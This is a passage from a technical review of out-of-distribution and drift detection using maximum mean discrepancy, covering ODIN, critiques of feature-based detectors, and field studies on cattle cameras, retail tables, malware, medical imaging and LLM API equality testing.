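An older paper, *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks*, comes closer to connecting the two approaches. It introduced ODIN, a detector that uses a classifier's softmax output. ODIN first changes each pixel by a small amount ε in the direction that raises the highest class probability. It then divides the logits by a large number T, often 1,000, before applying the softmax, and flags the image if the highest probability is below a threshold. The pixel change tends to raise this probability more for ID images than for OOD ones. With a DenseNet trained on CIFAR-10 and the threshold set to accept 95% of ID images, ODIN cut the share of cropped TinyImageNet photographs accepted as ID from 34.7% to 4.3%.

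The paper also measured the MMD between the ID and OOD image sets, using a Gaussian kernel on the images themselves. It mentions no network features, so this is an MMD on raw pixels. The detector does not use this MMD, which only describes how far apart the sets are.

The most informative case used a random split of the CIFAR-100 classes into 80 ID classes (CIFAR-80) and 20 OOD classes (CIFAR-20). The table compares CIFAR-20 with other OOD sets for classifiers trained on CIFAR-80. The last two columns give the share of OOD images that ODIN accepted at the 95% threshold. LSUN and iSUN contain photographs of scenes.

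| OOD set | MMD from CIFAR-80 | Accepted, DenseNet | Accepted, Wide ResNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSUN, cropped | 0.43 | 20.9% | 45.5% |
| TinyImageNet, cropped | 0.40 | 22.7% | 46.7% |
| LSUN, resized | 0.120 | 45.9% | 49.0% |
| iSUN, resized | 0.116 | 50.2% | 51.1% |
| TinyImageNet, resized | 0.095 | 46.3% | 48.8% |
| CIFAR-20 | 0.057 | 81.1% | 78.3% |

Detection got harder as the MMD shrank. CIFAR-20 had the smallest MMD and the worst detection, with an AUROC of only 0.778 using the DenseNet. In one example from the paper, the network's outputs for an OOD image of a red pepper closely resembled its outputs for an apple, an ID class.

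The kernel's stated width depends on the scale of the pixels, as in *Failing Loudly*. This dependence probably didn't affect the ranking, since the energy distance, which has no width to set, gives the six sets the same order.

The correlation is weaker evidence than it looks. With the Wide ResNet, the share of accepted images rose by only about three percentage points as the MMD fell from 0.43 to 0.095. Nearly all of the increase came with CIFAR-20, which differs from the other sets in two ways. Its images come from the same collection as the ID images, which keeps the pixel MMD small, and its classes are of the same general kind as the ID classes, which makes them hard for a classifier to tell apart.

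In a second result from the paper, the DenseNet trained on CIFAR-10 detected CIFAR-100 images with an AUROC of 0.898, while the one trained on CIFAR-100 detected CIFAR-10 images with an AUROC of only 0.767. Pixel distance doesn't easily explain this gap, because the MMD between two sets is the same in both directions. The classifiers did differ in accuracy, at about 95% on CIFAR-10 and 77% on CIFAR-100. How well a network detects a shift depends partly on what it has learned, which a pixel MMD doesn't measure.

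### The "wrong questions" critique

Li and colleagues (2025) argue that better scores cannot fix feature-based detection. A feature-based detector determines whether an image's features are far from those of the training images, but the user wants to know whether the image comes from a different distribution. The answers can differ in two ways.

**Indistinguishable features.** A classifier may not learn the features that distinguish an unseen class from the classes it was trained on. Li and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 to 95% accuracy on three CIFAR-10 classes: airplanes, cats and trucks. When they tested it on images of dogs, the dogs' features almost entirely overlapped with the cats', and the Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than chance.

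To measure how common this is in larger networks, they trained an "oracle", a linear classifier, on the features of both ID and OOD images, which gave it information that no real detector has. They then tested it on further images of both kinds. They treat the gap between its AUROC and a perfect score as the error that no feature-based method can remove. The OOD sets were Textures, iNaturalist and ImageNet-OOD, which contains photographs from the full ImageNet collection in classes that don't overlap with the usual 1,000. Even with features from ViT-G/14 DINOv2, a very large network pretrained on internet images without labels, the oracle's error on ImageNet-OOD was over 5%.

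Calling this error irreducible is a little too strong, because a linear classifier can separate two groups only with a flat boundary, and a curved one might do better on the same features. Still, the oracle shows that much of the difference between these sets is hard to find even when one knows what to look for.

Even if some features separate the OOD images, a distance that uses all the features can perform poorly because ordinary variation in the irrelevant ones obscures the difference. Suppose the features are independent and normally distributed with variance 1, and OOD images differ only by a shift of 3 in one feature. The Mahalanobis distance then has an AUROC of about 0.97 using that feature alone, about 0.76 using 32 features, and about 0.58 using 512.

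Li and colleagues tested this with a second oracle. They found the main directions of variation in the combined ID and OOD features and kept the top 32, 64, 128 or 256, whichever gave the Mahalanobis distance the highest AUROC. This raised the AUROC by more than 10 percentage points on average across four ImageNet classifiers. For the two vision transformers, the AUROC rose almost to that of the linear classifier.

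A user can't copy this, because choosing the directions requires OOD images, and the best directions depend on which OOD images are used. With a small vision transformer, the 32 directions that helped most with ImageNet-OOD worsened detection of Textures and iNaturalist. Refinements such as ViM, which estimate the irrelevant directions from ID data alone, gave little or no improvement on ImageNet-OOD with the transformers.

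A further experiment undermines the reasoning for using the covariance matrix. Li and colleagues gradually replaced the covariance of a ResNet-50's features with the identity matrix, which turns the Mahalanobis distance into Euclidean distance. At every step, the normal distributions fitted the ID features less well, but the AUROC on ImageNet-OOD rose. In the earlier example, the factor of 10 for the second direction describes the training data correctly, but it helps detection only if OOD images differ in that direction.

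Logits have the same problem with overlapping features, because the network computes them from the features. Ambiguous images can also produce logits similar to those of OOD images. Many ImageNet photographs show objects from several classes, and classifiers are rightly uncertain about them. When Li and colleagues used just these photographs as the ID set, scores based on uncertainty separated them from ImageNet-OOD with an AUROC of only about 0.6.

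### Would raw data recover what the features lost?

The pixels of a dog photograph contain all the information that distinguishes it from a photograph of a cat, including any that a network discards, but a pixel distance may not reflect that information. Nobody has reported a pixel score for the experiment with airplanes, cats and trucks. Density estimates on pixels did poorly in the one-class CIFAR-10 experiment of Ruff and colleagues, and there is little reason to expect pixel scores to do better here, because dogs and cats appear against similar backgrounds.

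Li and colleagues don't recommend returning to raw data either. Every new photograph differs from every training photograph in some detail, so a detector must ignore most differences. They imagine ID data with 1,000 breeds of dogs and 10 breeds of cats. A perfect model of how often each breed occurs would give a typical dog a hundredth of the likelihood of a typical cat, which is useless for finding other animals. Detection therefore needs a description that keeps only the relevant differences, which depend on what the user counts as OOD.

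Their experiments with generative models support the same conclusion. They trained normalising flows of different sizes on CelebA's celebrity portraits, and the flows that modelled the portraits best weren't consistently better at detecting CIFAR-10 images. A diffusion model trained on ImageNet failed badly on Textures, and it could often restore noisy texture images accurately although it wasn't trained on any.

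Methods that use raw data are more likely to detect changes in appearance. In the surgical videos, smoke often covers only parts of the frame that contain no instrument. Encoding this smoke would do little to help a network recognise instruments, and Gutbrod and colleagues found that the network's features hardly encoded it. They expect that smoke would affect the features more if the classifier had to identify organs. They also cite earlier work on medical scans in which simple methods based on the distribution of brightness values did about as well as methods using deeper layers. They suggest comparing the input data directly with the training data as a complement to network-based detection, but they did not test this on their benchmark.

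Earlier layers offer a compromise because they keep more of the image than the penultimate features, but using them helps only if the later layers have lost the difference between the familiar and the out-of-distribution inputs. For a Wide ResNet trained on CIFAR-100, Ndiour and colleagues found that the Mahalanobis distance detected SVHN's house numbers with an AUROC of 0.736 at the examined layer closest to the output and 0.915 at the one furthest from it. A ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 showed no such trend, with an AUROC of 0.952 at the examined layer closest to the output, 0.864 at the next one back and 0.946 at the one before that.

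### How defenders of features respond

Defenders of feature-based detection have mostly responded by building better detectors rather than by rebutting the criticism directly. Hassan and colleagues partly agree with it. They describe a mismatch between learning features for classification and detecting OOD inputs, but attribute much of the lost information to the averaging step near the end of the network. If they are right, the network computes useful evidence that standard detectors discard, and the improvement on Swin-B supports this. Their approach doesn't help with evidence that the network never computed. They also consider generative models less reliable than classifiers for this task.

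Rakotoarivony argues for combining detectors because distance scores tend to fail on near-OOD images, while classifier scores tend to fail on far-OOD images. His combination averaged 0.941 with BiT on the four far-OOD sets in the first table, compared with 0.899 for ViM. Li and colleagues reply that combinations don't consistently beat the individual detectors, and that no combination can distinguish images that have the same features.

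Another response is to train on more data, so that the network learns features beyond those its own classes require. Li and colleagues agree that this generally helps, though slowly. They compared 54 networks and found that those pretrained on the full ImageNet collection did unusually well on ImageNet-OOD, but they warn that the ImageNet-OOD photographs come from that same collection.

Users can also give the network examples of OOD data during training. Li and colleagues trained a classifier on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of a third, "OOD" class. It then recognised bottles and cans as OOD but not hamsters and mice, which are closer to the ID classes. Training a CIFAR-10 classifier to be uncertain about a large set of outliers improved detection on most OOD sets with new classes, but lowered the classifier's accuracy by more than 10% on images that had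 only changed in appearance.

The oracles also set a standard that no practical detector can meet, since they learn from the OOD data they are tested on. The impossibility results of Fang and colleagues apply to detectors on pixels as well as on features, so both depend on a guess about which differences will matter. The critique is most damaging where that guess is built into the classifier's training, as with the network whose training did not require it to tell dogs from cats.

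## Evidence from field data: cameras, tables, software and text

Most experiments on MMD use public image sets with shifts that researchers created or chose. Fewer use field data, and hardly any of those compare raw data with learned features on the same shift. The field studies are more useful for showing which shifts MMD can detect in practice and what an alarm means than for making that comparison.

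### Sixty cows and five camera positions

In *Cross-Camera Cow Identification via Disentangled Representation Learning*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran MMD on raw pixels to detect a natural shift. They filmed 60 dairy cows on a Chinese farm along the route from the barn to the milking parlour and back. Cameras at five positions yielded 7,378 images, each cropped to the cow's trunk. Two positions gave side views, two gave front or rear views, and one gave an overhead view. Lighting and backgrounds also differed, and the overhead cameras were a different model.

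A permutation test on the pixels gave a p-value far below 0.05 for each of the ten pairs of camera positions, so MMD on raw pixels can detect a change of camera or scene. The experiment did not test whether it can detect unfamiliar animals, because the same 60 cows walked past every camera. Such a test would need images of familiar and unfamiliar cows from the same camera. Unfamiliar cows would probably be much harder to detect, since two groups of black-and-white cows can have nearly the same average image even though every coat pattern is different.

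Wang and colleagues do not report the test's sample sizes or kernel width, or describe a control comparison between two sets of images from the same camera. Such a control would be useful because a permutation test assumes independent images, and images of one cow on one walk resemble each other. However, the cameras' views differ so much that the camera effect is hardly in doubt.

This shift was harmful. A ResNet-50 trained to recognise the cows at four positions correctly identified an average of only 51.9% of them at the fifth. Its accuracy ranged from 70.3% for one walking-aisle view to 9.9% for the overhead view. The p-values were tiny for every pair, so they could not have predicted this range. A small p-value is strong evidence that two distributions differ, but it doesn't measure how much the difference affects a classifier.

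### A shopping table with injected drift

Pullu and colleagues, who also reproduced part of *Failing Loudly*, tested MMD by injecting artificial drift into a table of 137.5 million rows. The table feeds the recommendation system of Trendyol, a Turkish online shop. Of its 158 columns of single numbers, 148 contained only zeros. The other ten held three identifiers, the size of a product collection, and six measures of the collection's similarity to a "seed" item.

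They added a yes-or-no label as an eleventh column. Before the drift, the label was "yes" if the collection had any image similarity to its seed item, which was true of 22% of rows. The drift switched some rows to a rule based on text similarity, which gives "yes" for 45% of rows. The other ten columns stayed the same. At full strength, the strong drift changed about 26% of the labels and the weak drift about 1.4%.

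Pullu and colleagues divided the table into 50 stretches and compared each one with a fixed reference set. They ran an exact MMD test on small subsamples and an approximate version, based on random Fourier features, on whole stretches.

| | Exact MMD | Random Fourier features |
|---|---|---|
| Rows from each stretch | 3,000 | about 2.75 million |
| Reference rows | 3,000 | 100,000 |
| Alarms without injected drift | 98.4% | 3.2% |
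| Alarms with strong drift | 100% | 80.4% |
| Alarms with weak drift | 100% | 0% |
| Time per stretch | 36 seconds | 2.7 seconds |

The exact test was useless here because it raised an alarm almost everywhere. Pullu and colleagues suspect that the cause was the kernel width, which varied by a few percent because the median heuristic set it separately for each stretch. This explanation seems insufficient, because a permutation test keeps its false positive rate at any width, as long as it uses the same width for every reshuffling.

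The MMD alarms more likely came from two identifier columns, which Pullu and colleagues found had caused the KS test on individual columns to raise an alarm at every stretch too. For both tests, they had taken the first 20,000 rows of each stretch and the first 10,000 rows of the reference table, and these samples contained different identifiers. The exact MMD test drew its 3,000 rows from these samples. The KS statistic was about 0.20 for the identifiers but only 0.06 for the drifting label. In a normally distributed column, a KS statistic of 0.20 would correspond to a mean shift of about half a standard deviation, which MMD would detect almost every time with 3,000 rows and 11 columns. The MMD alarms may therefore have reflected a real difference between the samples that was unrelated to the injected drift. Removing the identifiers would test this explanation, but Pullu and colleagues left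 that to future work.

They used 29 stretches from before the drift began to set the approximate version's alarm threshold at 0.003, so that ordinary variation between stretches would rarely trigger it. This version detected 95% of the stretches with sudden drift but only 71% of those with gradual drift, whose early stretches contain little change. These rates come from one run per scenario, and the false alarm rate includes the 29 stretches used to set the threshold.

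The false alarms apparently all came from one stretch of the data. Its collections were 19% larger on average than those in the reference set, and its similarity scores were 11% to 13% lower. Nobody had injected this difference, so MMD had detected a natural shift. The same stretch also largely determined the threshold.

The arithmetic of mixtures explains why the weak drift went undetected. Let P be the distribution of rows under the old rule and V their distribution under the new one. If a share w of rows follows the new rule, the drifted data follow Q = (1 − w)P + wV, and

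MMD²(P, Q) = w² MMD²(P, V).

At full strength, w was 0.45 for the strong drift and 0.025 for the weak drift, which made the squared MMD 324 times smaller for the weak drift. If a strong drift had a squared MMD at the threshold of 0.003, the same drift at the weak setting would have a squared MMD of about 0.00001, far below the average of 0.0002 for stretches without injected drift. Using more rows would help little if most of that 0.0002 comes from natural variation between stretches.

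### Columns that already serve as features

Some of Trendyol's columns are not strictly raw data. They contain lists of 128 to 415 numbers that describe items, or cosine similarities, which compare two such lists. Pullu and colleagues don't explain how Trendyol produces the lists, but they usually come from neural networks. MMD on this table may therefore have used learned features without a separate step to extract them.

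Raw table columns can also work like learned features. People usually record a column because it is relevant to some decision, and it means the same thing in every row, whereas the same pixel position may show an ear in one photograph and grass in the next. Distances between table rows are therefore more likely to reflect relevant differences than distances between images, provided the columns have comparable scales.

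Identifiers are an exception. A Gaussian kernel treats account 500 as more similar to account 501 than to account 9,000, even though account numbers don't measure similarity. Choosing which columns to test is therefore a form of feature design, and a poor choice can hide the shift of interest.

### Malware that changes over time

In *Concept Drift Detection and Adaptive Retraining of Malware Classification Models*, Berruz Chungata, Jureček and colleagues (2026) used MMD on raw columns to track a natural shift in 23,190 malicious Android apps dated from 2005 to 2020. Each app was described by 470 numbers, including the permissions it requested and the system calls it made. They sorted the apps of five malware families by date, divided each family into batches of 50, and compared each batch with the previous one.

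Nobody knows exactly when these families changed, so Berruz Chungata and colleagues couldn't measure detection rates. Instead, they retrained a classifier after each alarm and measured how accurately it distinguished the families. They compared MMD with two other detectors, one that monitors how well the apps form clusters and one that monitors how many apps a one-class SVM treats as outliers. The table gives average results for a small neural network at a typical setting of each detector.

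| When the classifier was retrained | Accuracy | Retraining avoided |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 0.825 | 100% |
| After MMD alarms | 0.938 | 69% |
| After clustering alarms | 0.948 | 58% |
| After one-class SVM alarms | 0.949 | 65% |
| At every batch | 0.967 | 0% |

Retraining after MMD alarms achieved about 80% of the accuracy gain of constant retraining with less than a third of the training. But the study did not compare this with retraining at fixed intervals, such as every third batch, which would take about as much training. So it is unclear how much of the gain came from the timing of the alarms. The researchers also tuned the classifiers on the test apps and describe the resulting accuracies as upper bounds.

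They suggest that the SVM did slightly better because it responds to changes that affect a classifier, while MMD responds to any statistical change. The choice of reference data could also explain the result. MMD compared each batch only with the one before, so it could miss a slow change that never produced a large difference between neighbouring batches. The SVM kept its reference batch until the next alarm. Testing MMD with the same kind of reference would show which explanation is right.

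### Retinal photographs and chest X-rays

Medical monitoring studies have mostly used MMD on learned features. Koch, Baumgartner and Berens (2024), in *Distribution shift detection for the postmarket surveillance of medical AI algorithms*, simulated shifts in 130,486 real retinal photographs by restricting the new set to certain patients or images. They compared MMD using a trained deep kernel with a classifier trained to tell the two sets apart. The table gives detection rates after training on 1,000 images, with both methods using 96-by-96-pixel images.

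| New set contains only | MMD, 100 test images | MMD, 500 test images | Classifier, 100 test images | Classifier, 500 test images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with other eye diseases | 0.40 | 1.00 | 0.94 | 1.00 |
| One ethnic group | 0.35 | 1.00 | 0.78 | 0.89 |
| Images of barely adequate quality | 0.15 | 0.42 | 0.45 | 0.98 |
| Female patients | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.07 | 0.07 |

The classifier usually needed fewer test images than the deep kernel, whereas Liu and colleagues had found deep kernels better on simpler images. Koch and colleagues suspect the reason is that researchers have more experience training classifiers. The first three shifts only made an existing kind of image more common. In another shift, the new images were too poor to interpret, and the reference set contained no such images. MMD detected this shift every time with only 100 training images and 200 test images.

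Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data*, studied a natural shift in 239,235 chest X-rays from a Canadian hospital group. They applied MMD to an autoencoder's features combined with the outputs of a diagnostic classifier. The test detected the first wave of COVID-19 after some delay, while the classifier's AUROC for its usual diagnoses stayed stable. The test doesn't identify what changed in the images. The pandemic brought a new disease and probably also changed which patients came for X-rays.

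They also simulated changes in the mix of patients, with 4,000 images in each set. The same test detected a 5% increase in patients aged 18 to 35, but it detected an increase in patients over 65 only when it reached 30%. For male patients, the increase had to reach 40%, and with only 500 images the test never detected a change. Kore and colleagues point out that a small clinic may need months to collect 4,000 X-rays, and by then an alarm may be too late to help.

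### Alarms without harm, and harm without alarms

A significant shift need not harm a model, because the model may ignore whatever changed. Badea, Rotaru and colleagues (2026), in *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?*, constructed an exact example with chest X-ray classifiers. The last layer of each classifier converts 1,024 features h into scores

z = Wh + b,

where W is a matrix of weights and b is a fixed vector. If a vector δ satisfies Wδ = 0, then W(h + δ) + b = Wh + b, so adding δ to the features of every image leaves all the scores the same. Badea and colleagues made six such changes. MMD on 64 principal components of the features raised an alarm for all six, while MMD on the scores for five diagnoses raised none. The feature alarms were correct, but no prediction had changed.

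They then altered the X-rays themselves in 30 ways, including noise, blur and rotation. MMD raised an alarm in 97% of cases when applied to the features and in 52% when applied to the scores. In a typical case, about 87% of the squared change in the features lay in directions that had no effect on the five scores.

Badea and colleagues also tried to predict harm from the size of each signal. They measured harm mainly by the rise in the Brier score, the average squared difference between predicted probabilities and true outcomes. MMD on features predicted this rise no better than guessing the average rise from other kinds of alteration, while the change in the average predicted probability cut the prediction error by more than half. But when they measured harm as a loss of AUROC, MMD on features gave the smallest error of the nine signals, and the change in average probability did worse than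 guessing. Whether features or outputs give the better warning therefore depends on which measure of harm matters to the user.

The study offers little evidence about raw pixels, because its pixel signal was not an MMD test and compared only the averages of 64 numbers computed from shrunken images. This signal was no better than guessing for the Brier score and only slightly better for AUROC.

A shift can also make predictions worse without triggering an alarm. On two further networks, Badea and colleagues made small changes to the features that shifted the scores directly. MMD on the features missed all six changes, although the larger ones raised the Brier score. MMD on the scores detected the four larger ones.

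A shift can improve one measure of performance while worsening another. In the retinal photographs, the model graded patients with other eye diseases less accurately than the rest (0.84 compared with 0.87), but it caught 82% of their cases that needed referral, compared with 58% for the others. Koch and colleagues therefore treat an alarm as a reason to investigate, since the test alone cannot show whether the model needs correction.

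### Text written by language models

MMD can run directly on text if the kernel compares strings. *Model Equality Testing* (2024), by Gao, Liang and Guestrin, uses it to check whether a provider really serves the language model a customer is paying for. The customer collects answers from the service and from a trusted copy of the model, then tests whether the two sets follow the same distribution. This test compares model outputs and doesn't detect OOD inputs, but it shows how MMD works on raw text.

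The test uses a kernel based on Hamming distance, which is the number of positions at which two strings differ. In its simplest form, the kernel counts the positions at which they agree. "Cat sat" and "cat ran" agree at five of seven positions, counting the space. For answers to one prompt, the squared MMD is then

MMD² = Σ_i Σ_c [P_i(c) − Q_i(c)]²,

where P_i(c) and Q_i(c) are the probabilities of symbol c at position i. This kernel is not characteristic. If one model answers "ab" or "cd" equally often, and another answers "ad" or "cb" equally often, each position has the same distribution under both models and the MMD is zero.

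A kernel that equals 1 for identical answers and 0 otherwise can in principle detect any difference, but it needs far more data because long answers rarely repeat exactly. Gao and colleagues chose the Hamming kernel because it has more power with small samples, although it cannot detect some differences. They report that it works well for common changes such as fine-tuning, watermarking and quantisation, which stores a model's weights at lower precision.

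*Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) found the test much weaker against quantisation. For smaller models, its power stayed below 0.2 and was usually close to 0.05, the rate expected from false alarms alone. The study also found large MMDs between copies of the same model when providers ran them with different software. It calls these false results, but they may reflect real differences in the text, since software can change a model's outputs even when the weights are the same. In that case, the test correctly detected a difference between the distributions, but this was not evidence that a provider had substituted another model.

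### What drift-detection software recommends

Berruz Chungata and colleagues ran their MMD tests with Alibi Detect, the library whose CIFAR-10 example applies MMD only after reducing the images' dimensionality. Seldon's *Maximum Mean Discrepancy*, the library's general guide to the test, also advises reducing high-dimensional data first. For text, it recommends embeddings, features from a pretrained language network. It warns that, strictly speaking, a test on embeddings does not test the input distribution, because the network's training also affects the result.

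In *Shift Happens*, Bhope, Venkateswaran and colleagues (2025) follow the same practice in a system that trains models across many separate data holders, but they tested the system only on benchmark data. The field studies don't show whether reduction helps, because none ran MMD on the same data with and without it.

Reduction is optional in Alibi Detect, and other settings can matter as much. Two of its three backends set the kernel width to the median distance between points by default, but the third, KeOps, uses the mean, so switching backends can change the test. Users can also average over several widths, or set the width once from the reference data so that it doesn't vary between batches. Another setting replaces the reference data with the most recent inputs. This prevents repeated alarms about a change the user has already accepted, but makes slow drift harder to detect.
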